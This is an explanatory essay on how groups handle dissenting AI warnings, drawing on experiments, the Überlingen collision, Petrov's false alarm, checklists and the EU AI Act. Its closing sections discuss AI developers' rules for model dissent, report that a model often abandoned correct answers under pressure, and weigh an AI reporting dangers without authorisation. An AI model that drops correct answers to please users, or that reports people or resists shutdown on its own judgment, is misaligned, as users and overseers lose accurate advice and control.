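When people's errors overlap heavily with one another's but not with the AI's, the tree can outperform a majority vote even if the AI is somewhat less accurate than the people, because an extra colleague adds little new information. In six datasets of individual judgments, the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. This result supports asking one clinician and the AI for separate opinions first, then bringing in other clinicians only if the two disagree.

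Groups that want to keep some discussion could use the Delphi method, in which people give their opinions and reasons anonymously, read everyone else's, and revise their own over several rounds. Collins's *Improving deliberation* cites a review in which Delphi groups did better than a statistical combination of separate opinions in 12 of 14 studies. An AI could give its opinion anonymously in the first round, before any answer could influence the others. However, the studies tested human groups, so they do not show whether members would give the AI's opinion enough weight.

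Collins also describes a small experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek that illustrates why first opinions are worth recording. Groups of five students forecast a shop's sales, and some groups chose their best member to answer for them. These members tended to move towards the group's average during the discussion, which made their forecasts about 8.5% less accurate than their original ones. A clinician with a well-founded doubt could abandon it during a discussion in the same way.

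### When one person hears two opinions

A second opinion has a different effect if the first person hears it and still makes the decision. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), in three experiments with 1,280 online participants. Each participant worked alone, judging whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative with an AI that got 15 of them right. Participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and some also saw a second opinion.

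In the first experiment, second opinions from other people reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. Participants took longer to decide when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI. In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This made no significant difference, and in two of the four versions the second opinion lowered accuracy.

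The quality of the second opinions may explain part of this result. One set came from people who agreed with the AI on only about six of the 20 reviews. The AI was right on 15, so those people could have been right on about 11 at most. Participants followed the AI less when such a person disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. A skilled specialist's second opinion might help more, but the experiment shows that a poor objection can make people lose trust in a correct AI.

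In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Among those who asked at least once, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for another opinion may differ from those who don't, so asking may not have caused the improvement.

Suppose the junior physician sees the sepsis warning and asks a colleague in the corridor, who says the patient sounds fine. The physician will probably trust the warning less, even if the colleague knows little about the case. The tree avoids this because the second person examines the patient and makes the decision, instead of giving the first person another reason to keep their view.

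### A language model as devil's advocate

Other procedures leave the decision with the group but try to improve its discussion. A devil's advocate is a person or program assigned to argue against a position regardless of belief. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this job to GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. The 350 people they recruited online worked in 120 groups of two or three to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a separate AI's recommendation and discussed the case. The majority's final view became the group's decision.

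The researchers tested four kinds of advocate. Two argued against the AI's recommendation, and two argued against the group's initial majority view. In each pair, one posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent, while the other kept replying to members' arguments. Groups in a fifth condition had no advocate.

Only the interactive advocate that argued against the AI significantly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points on a case that half of the groups get right. Neither advocate that argued against the majority significantly affected accuracy or how well groups used the AI.

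The evidence for a difference between the two targets is weak. The successful result had a p-value of 0.047, and with four designs tested, chance alone could produce at least one such result up to about one time in six. A direct comparison of advocates arguing against the AI with advocates arguing against the majority fell just short of significance. Only 40 groups had an advocate against the majority, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

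The result is even less encouraging for minority warnings because, when an AI warns a unanimous group, an advocate that argues against the AI takes the group's side. An advocate would have to argue against the majority to support the warning. The design that worked in the experiment would give the sepsis team more arguments for discharge. It might still help by making the team examine the warning in detail, but it could also give them a respectable reason to dismiss it.

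Chiang and colleagues suggest that this advocate may have failed because its arguments were unpersuasive or because it undermined members' confidence. Advocates sometimes repeated themselves or asked about facts that nobody had, and one participant suggested letting "the devil dance by its own". A newer model would probably argue better, but groups might not like it any more. The groups whose interactive advocate argued against the AI were the most accurate, yet their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5) than people in groups without an advocate did (4.4). A hospital that judged such a tool by staff satisfaction might therefore remove one that improved accuracy.

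### Why people discount assigned dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a researcher on minority influence, compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Each participant favoured a low award and read messages the researchers had written in advance, in which two of the other members appeared to agree. In some groups, the third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases.

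Participants who faced sincere dissent then listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts that supported their own position. The devil's advocate was meant to make participants consider the other side, but seems to have prompted them to build a better defence of their own position.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the advocate's real beliefs mattered. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then suggested solutions. Some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, some knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument, and others did not know the advocate's view. None of these versions significantly increased the number or quality of solutions, but a sincere dissenter who used the same script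 increased both.

The advocate who believed the assigned argument is the most revealing case. This advocate held the same opinion and used the same words as the sincere dissenter, and the participants knew it. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play a role. Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot change the mind of someone who is acting. She makes a similar point in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

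These experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether groups reached more accurate decisions. The messages were also scripted, so they could not be adapted to what participants wrote. Collins describes the wider evidence on devil's advocates as mixed and dependent on the setting. Still, the findings are a reason for a hospital to worry about how it introduces an AI that challenges its staff.

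### An AI that objects by design

If an AI would object whatever the facts were, its objection is no evidence that the group is wrong, and people have good reason to discount it. The objection may still contain a useful argument, such as a reminder about a blood result, but the group has to judge that argument on its merits. A genuine warning depends on the facts of the case, so it can be evidence that the group is wrong.

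Using one system for both warnings and routine challenges can make its warnings much less informative. Suppose the AI in the screening example also challenges a random 20% of the cases where it finds nothing wrong, to keep staff alert, and staff cannot tell these challenges from warnings. It would then object in 92% of cases with sick patients, up from 90%, and in 24% of cases with healthy ones, up from 5%, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 18 to about 3.8. For a patient the careful panel had cleared, an objection would mean a 0.8% chance of illness instead of 3.7%. A hospital that wants both functions should label routine challenges clearly and keep them separate from warnings.

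Labeling an AI a devil's advocate could also weaken its genuine warnings. In Nemeth's second experiment, the advocate with a sincere opinion had the same grounds for dissent as the sincere dissenter, but the assigned role still removed the benefit. By analogy, staff might discount a genuine sepsis warning if the hospital had introduced the software as its devil's advocate. None of these studies tested the same AI warning with and without that label, so this is a guess.

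People sometimes act on criticism that they know is artificial. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students, working alone, drafted a redesign of a city's website for reporting problems such as potholes. Some then received objections from the point of view of residents or city staff, and knew that an AI had written them. These students reported reconsidering their work more, and made more improvements, than those who only reflected on it. But students who followed written instructions for thinking about such conflicts also did better than those who only reflected, so much of the benefit may come from considering specific objections, whatever their source. The students were also improving a draft, which is easier than admitting that a shared diagnosis is wrong.

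### Supporting a human who disagrees

An AI's objections might also help a person who already has doubts. In *Beyond One User and One Model*, Wang and Kuang (2026) argue that if a system routinely raises disagreement as part of the work, no team member has to face the social consequences of being the dissenter. They propose this for teams analysing research data but do not test it in the paper.

An experiment with 96 people in 24 groups in South Korea supports only part of the argument. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, made three members of each group seniors and one a junior. The seniors received information that favoured a safe choice of team leader or contractor, while the junior's information favoured a bolder one. The seniors could decide whether the junior earned a bonus, although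 the researchers paid everyone equally in the end.

Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, a language model posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other 12, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

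| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI posts counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised when the AI posted counterarguments, but they did not feel significantly safer. One said the AI's dissent made them feel they were no longer the only person who stood out, much as an ally did for participants in Asch's experiments. This evidence comes from only 12 juniors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported similar benefits, but the matching figures indicate that both papers describe the same 12 groups.

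The AI had little visible effect on the outcome. Across the experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. This shows that a junior can feel better about a discussion without having much more influence over it. A hospital that introduced such a system could mistake a more comfortable discussion for one in which warnings were more likely to affect the decision. The tasks had no correct answer, so the result does not show that the seniors were wrong to insist.

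Having the AI relay the junior's messages backfired. Juniors had expected their opinions to carry more weight when the AI expressed them, but they saw the seniors dismiss them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the conversation could move on before then. Some disliked how the AI reworded their ideas.

Lee and colleagues mixed the junior's views with the AI's own counterarguments so that the seniors could not identify who disagreed. This also hid the fact that one of the messages came from a person with different information. In the sepsis case, a nurse who noticed that the patient was breathing fast might be safer from criticism if the AI raised the point for her. But the physicians would not know that someone had observed it at the bedside, and they could not ask her what she had seen.

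## Rules fixed in advance and formal channels for dissent

A team that hears a warning from a nurse, or from an AI speaking for her, can still decide on the spot to ignore it. An organisation can instead decide in advance who must act on a warning, who must check it and who must answer it. Aviation adopted one of the strictest such rules after an automated system and an air traffic controller gave a crew opposite instructions.

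### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both planes and a third aircraft from two desks while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the final minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar.

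Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It first announces nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
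| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | – |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb". The crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend". The pilot obeys |
| 33 | A copilot points out the TCAS instruction. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | – |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | – |
| 22 | – | TCAS: "increase descent" |
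| 13 | – | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot objects again | – |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die | |

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. Only the copilot, who had no duties on that flight, questioned the descent, and the two pilots at the controls never discussed the conflict between the controller's instruction and TCAS. The BFU concluded that the instructor ignored the copilot because he himself did not doubt the controller. It also assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller's instruction came seven seconds before the TCAS command, which was apparently enough time for the crew to commit to descending.

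The crew's choice was understandable, because the controller had mentioned the conflicting traffic and seemed to have the situation under control. But he could not see the TCAS instructions, and he told the crew that the other plane was to their right when it was to their left. Nobody in the Tupolev or in Zurich realised that the Boeing was descending too.

The planes collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude. If the Boeing's pilots had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed safely beneath them. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart. They collided because only one crew obeyed. A fixed rule therefore helps by letting each crew predict what the other will do, whether or not TCAS is more accurate than a controller.

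The Tupolev crew had no such clear rule. Its operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS an aid for when the crew had no contact with a controller. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "back-up". *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that American regulations already gave TCAS priority, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address conflicts between TCAS and a controller. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines planes with 677 people on board had nearly collided in almost the same way.

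### Giving the machine priority

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, sets out the current international procedure. Pilots must follow TCAS immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless the manoeuvre would itself endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

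Once a pilot reports an advisory, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* also bars the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time the controller is not responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart. A pilot who follows the advisory therefore knows in advance that the controller will not interfere, and the controller knows that he will not have to answer for the result, but hospitals rarely give clinicians either assurance.

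Pilots still often respond poorly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. One scoring method compared the aircraft's climb or descent with a fixed target, and the other allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the limits on how fast an aircraft can change course.

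| | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response, fixed target | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct response, allowing for reaction time | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, allowing for reaction time | 31.4% | 28.4% |

By either method, at most 33% of responses to instructions to climb or descend were correct. Most of the others were too weak. By the more lenient method, over 80% of crews across all types of advisory responded correctly or at least moved in the right direction, and only about 5% of those told to climb or descend did the opposite, as the Tupolev's crew had. Radar records only how each aircraft moved, so these data can't distinguish crews who disagreed with the advisory from those who were slow to respond.

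An earlier study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, according to Fortune (2015). The methods behind the two figures probably differ too much to show a trend, and neither figure covers how pilots behaved before the rule. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) still listed ignored advisories among Europe's top five operational safety hazards. The European regulator, EASA, has warned that crews could read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory if they think they can see the other aircraft. Airbus uses autopilot and flight-director functions to help crews carry out the manoeuvre.

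### When obedience suits a learning system

TCAS is a simple automated advisor that gives a few set instructions about one kind of danger, and engineers can study its errors in simulations. The BFU argued that once TCAS issues an advisory, the crew has no better basis for a decision. That may not be true of an AI that warns about sepsis, or about anything a user describes.

A rule of obedience has to be better than letting people judge each warning. Let p be the share of warnings that are correct, and let a miss be k times as harmful as a false alarm. As before, H and F are the shares of correct and false warnings that people accept when left to themselves. Always obeying does less harm when

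p × k × (1 − H) > (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The left side is the harm from correct warnings that people would have rejected, and the right side is the harm from obeying false warnings that they would have rejected. If people cannot tell the two kinds of warning apart, H equals F and the formula reduces to the threshold given earlier, which is 4.8% when k is 20. But if people accept 80% of correct warnings and 40% of false ones, with the same k, the rule is worthwhile only when more than 13% of warnings are correct. The better people are at judging warnings, the more accurate the machine must be to justify making them obey it.

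An organisation can estimate these quantities for a narrow system whose software does not change. For a learning system, each update can change p, and experience with the new version can change H and F. A hospital that wanted an obedience rule for a sepsis model would need to test the current version on patients its own staff had cleared, and suspend the rule after each update until it had repeated the test. A chat assistant is a worse candidate for such a rule, because the hospital could infer little about its record on drug interactions from its record on sepsis.

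Even a simple system's past accuracy can be a poor guide to its current accuracy, because its errors can change with its surroundings. On 1 March 2025, several crews near Reagan National Airport in Washington received false TCAS alerts, although TCAS itself had not changed. Senator Ted Cruz said that the US Navy and the Secret Service had been testing anti-drone technology on a similar frequency, Fortune (2025) reported. According to FlightGlobal, the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration confirmed his account, including that the agency had warned against using that frequency. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to the headline of FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

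### The alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged false

The best-known argument against obeying machines comes from the night of 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported missiles launched from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre that had to validate such reports. The system reported one launch, then four more (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and judged the alarm false.

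He had other reasons for doubt. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year. According to Physics Today, he distrusted the new technology, and nothing unusual showed on ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight straight into a satellite's sensors, though this is a reconstruction.

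Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, retells the popular version of Petrov's story, in which he kept the alarm from his superiors and may have saved the world. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov reported it to them as false. Podvig adds that a satellite alarm could not have led straight to a launch. Several command centres stood between Petrov and the leadership. If every centre had believed the alarm, the leaders could have issued a preliminary command making a launch order technically possible, but they would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

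Petrov's judgment was one safeguard among several, and the others were rules fixed in advance. His case is weak evidence that people should overrule machines in general. He was one officer, not a group, and he had no prior view for the alarm to contradict. He is also famous because he was right, and an officer who wrongly dismissed a true alarm about something less important would not have become a symbol of good judgment.

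### What separates the two cases

| | TCAS advisory | Missile alarm | Sepsis warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger before the alarm | Two aircraft are already converging | A surprise attack is extremely unlikely on any given night | Few patients whom the team has cleared are septic |
| Cost of acting on a false alarm | A short climb or descent | Possibly a nuclear war | Tests, drugs or a night in hospital |
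| Whether people can undo the action | Yes | Not after a launch | Mostly |
| Time for a second source | Almost none | About 15 minutes | An hour or more for some tests |

The base rate alone makes the missile alarm doubtful. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack happens on one night in 100,000, and that the satellites detect 99% of attacks but raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights there would be about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being true. If radar would stay blank in only 5% of real attacks, a blank radar would lower that chance to about 0.05%.

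A 1% chance of a mid-air collision is easily enough to justify a short climb, but a 1% chance of an incoming attack does not justify a nuclear launch, because launching on a false alarm could cause the same catastrophe as missing a real attack. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the probability of an attack must be at least 50% to justify launching. The threshold is higher if waiting does little harm, for example because the country could still retaliate after being attacked. Podvig writes that Soviet planners expected enough of their missiles to survive for this.

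An alarm can prompt several possible actions, and those that are easier to undo need less evidence. Putting commanders on a conference call needs far less than a launch, just as a blood test needs less than treatment for sepsis. A hospital could therefore require staff to do a quick test before discharging any patient with a high score, while leaving the diagnosis to their judgment.

A second source helps only if its information arrives in time and it is prone to different errors. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar alone gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide, while satellites extended this to perhaps 30. Waiting for the radar would have used about half the available time. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated another satellite to the task, in a different orbit, so that sunlight could not blind both at once. In the Überlingen collision, the second source was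 a controller in Karlsruhe, who received an alert about the two planes more than two minutes beforehand and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but the line did not work.

### Rules between obeying and ignoring

Most minority warnings leave time for something between instant obedience and free choice, such as a mandatory pause. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires operating teams to stop at set points, confirm details aloud and raise concerns. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced it. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014), which covers 101 hospitals, reports a fall from only 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been due to chance. The difference may depend on whether teams use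 the pause to talk or just tick the boxes. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, and neither involved an AI.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people working alone followed fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when the design forced them to think, for example by making them wait for the AI's answer or decide before seeing it. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most. These delays came before the advice, so the experiment does not show whether a pause after a warning would make a group reconsider a decision it had already made. The group would probably need a task during the pause, such as measuring a patient's blood pressure again.

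A group can also escalate the disagreement to an uninvolved reviewer. The tie-breaker experiments described earlier support this if the reviewer is skilled and judges independently. Hospitals have tried something similar with medical emergency teams, which any member of staff can call when a patient meets set criteria. Hillman and colleagues' *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), a trial that randomised 23 Australian hospitals, found that the teams greatly increased emergency calls but did not significantly reduce cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions or unexpected deaths. Staff often failed to call even when a patient met the criteria. A hospital could avoid that failure by having the software page the reviewer automatically, but each false alarm would take up the reviewer's time.

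Requiring a reason for each override works better in some forms than others. Picking a reason from a list has done little in hospitals, as earlier sections described. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested a more demanding version in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Some clinicians had to type a justification, which would appear in the patient's record, when they prescribed antibiotics for an infection that probably did not need them. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, while the control group's fell from 24.1% to 13.1%.

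In that trial, the prompts nearly always pushed clinicians towards the right answer. If most of an AI's warnings are false, requiring a reason only for rejecting them will push people towards the wrong answer. A hospital could reduce the imbalance by asking staff for a one-sentence reason whether they accept or reject a warning, including what finding would change their decision. It should also let them write the reason afterwards in an emergency. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, the officials who investigated Petrov pressed him hard for failing to write down the details at once, although his decision had been correct.

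An organisation can also score every disagreement afterwards. Meeker and colleagues found that emails comparing clinicians with their best-performing peers reduced inappropriate prescribing too, from 19.9% to 3.7%. Airlines can already score TCAS responses from flight data, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add such scores to its safety dashboard in 2025. The announcement gives no results, so it is not evidence that scoring improves pilots' responses.

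Compliance rates depend heavily on how they are scored. Michalski and Drozdowski's two methods gave rates of 37.9% and 55.0% for the same advisories at the same moment. Both methods measure obedience, which is a sensible target only where the rule requires it. For minority warnings, the log would need to record the group's judgment before the warning, the AI's first answer, what the group did and what happened to the patient. If it recorded only the overrides that ended badly, it would make the AI look better than it is, much as the malpractice courts' sample of cases does.

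### What human channels for dissent can offer

Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections to policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel. Messages go to the department's policy planning staff, and the rules require a reply and forbid retaliation. In July 2021, about a month before the Taliban took Kabul, 23 officials at the embassy there used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left.

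That warning was right about the danger, but one famous success does not show how often dissenting diplomats are right. Many of their messages also concern what the United States ought to do, which later events cannot settle. The channel guarantees that someone will read and answer a message, but not that policy will change. It is also slow, since its rules normally allow 30 to 60 working days for a substantive reply. An AI needs no protection from retaliation, but a junior physician who agrees with it might. The duty to reply would be more useful to copy than that protection, because a group could no longer drop a warning without saying why.

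Some airlines use a two-challenge rule, under which a pilot who challenges a colleague twice about a dangerous situation and gets no adequate response takes control. Hospitals have adapted the rule so that staff state a concern twice, then take it to someone more senior. *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule* (Pian-Smith and colleagues, 2009) reports that trainee anaesthetists in simulated operations challenged their seniors more effectively after learning the rule. This finding doesn't show whether the teams' decisions improved.

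The Tupolev's copilot challenged the descent twice, but nobody had given him the authority to do more. Of the pilots on board, only the two commanders had received training in crew cooperation, and the instructor who dismissed the copilot's objection was qualified to teach it. An AI under a two-challenge rule should not take control. After its second unanswered warning, it could instead page a named person outside the group, who would have to respond before the patient left.

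### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The article therefore mainly protects against overreliance. It does not require similar safeguards against dismissing correct warnings.

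Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Suppose two checkers must both confirm a match, and each independently confirms 10% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. Together they would confirm only 1% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. That may be sensible when a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. For a sepsis warning, the same rule would make the more dangerous mistake, dismissing a correct warning, more common. A hospital should instead require two people to agree separately before a warning is dismissed. If each would independently dismiss 20%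 of correct warnings, both would dismiss only 4%, although they would also dismiss fewer false alarms.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

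American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, but only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on the software. This test determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product, not whether a clinician must follow its advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026.

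The test works best for advice that clinicians can check, and seeing the software's reasons may not be enough to check it. A physician can read that a score depends on pulse, temperature and a blood result without knowing whether the software has weighed them correctly. If she has two minutes before the patient leaves, she may have access to the basis for the score but too little time to review it.

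### Giving an AI a way to object

AI developers have begun to specify how a model should disagree. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give honest assessments even when they are unwelcome, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason. Claude may object to instructions by raising concerns in the conversation, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. It may also use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so. Anthropic rules out deception, sabotage and resistance to being shut down as forms of dissent. For now, it also asks Claude not to report misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, partly because it does not yet trust Claude's judgment about when to do so.

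OpenAI takes a similar approach in the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, the published guidelines for its models. OpenAI asks the models to voice concern when users seem to be acting against their own goals, but to leave the decision to the users.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 often abandoned correct answers. Allowing a model to object is of little use once it has abandoned its correct answer, so a hospital would do better to log the model's first answer automatically than to rely on the model to report a disagreement later.

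The main argument for a formal channel is that the person talking to the AI may be mistaken. If a senior physician reads the AI's warning and closes the window, the nurse and the next shift may never learn of it. A channel would also leave a record of warnings that the hospital could score for accuracy, and it would give the AI a permitted way to press a serious concern.

The main argument against letting an AI report dangers is that most of its reports could be false. Suppose an AI takes part in a million conversations, 100 of which involve a serious danger that people have missed. If it reports 90% of these and wrongly reports 0.5% of the rest, it will send 90 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its reports will be correct. People could also feed it false information to get a colleague investigated, and staff who know it can report them may stop telling it about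 their doubts and mistakes.

How serious these problems are depends on what a report leads to. If it prompts an uninvolved physician to spend five minutes with a patient, a hospital might accept 50 false reports for each correct one. If it goes to the police or a professional regulator, the same error rate would harm thousands of innocent people. The case is therefore strongest for an internal channel in which a named reviewer must reply and the AI cannot act on its own report.
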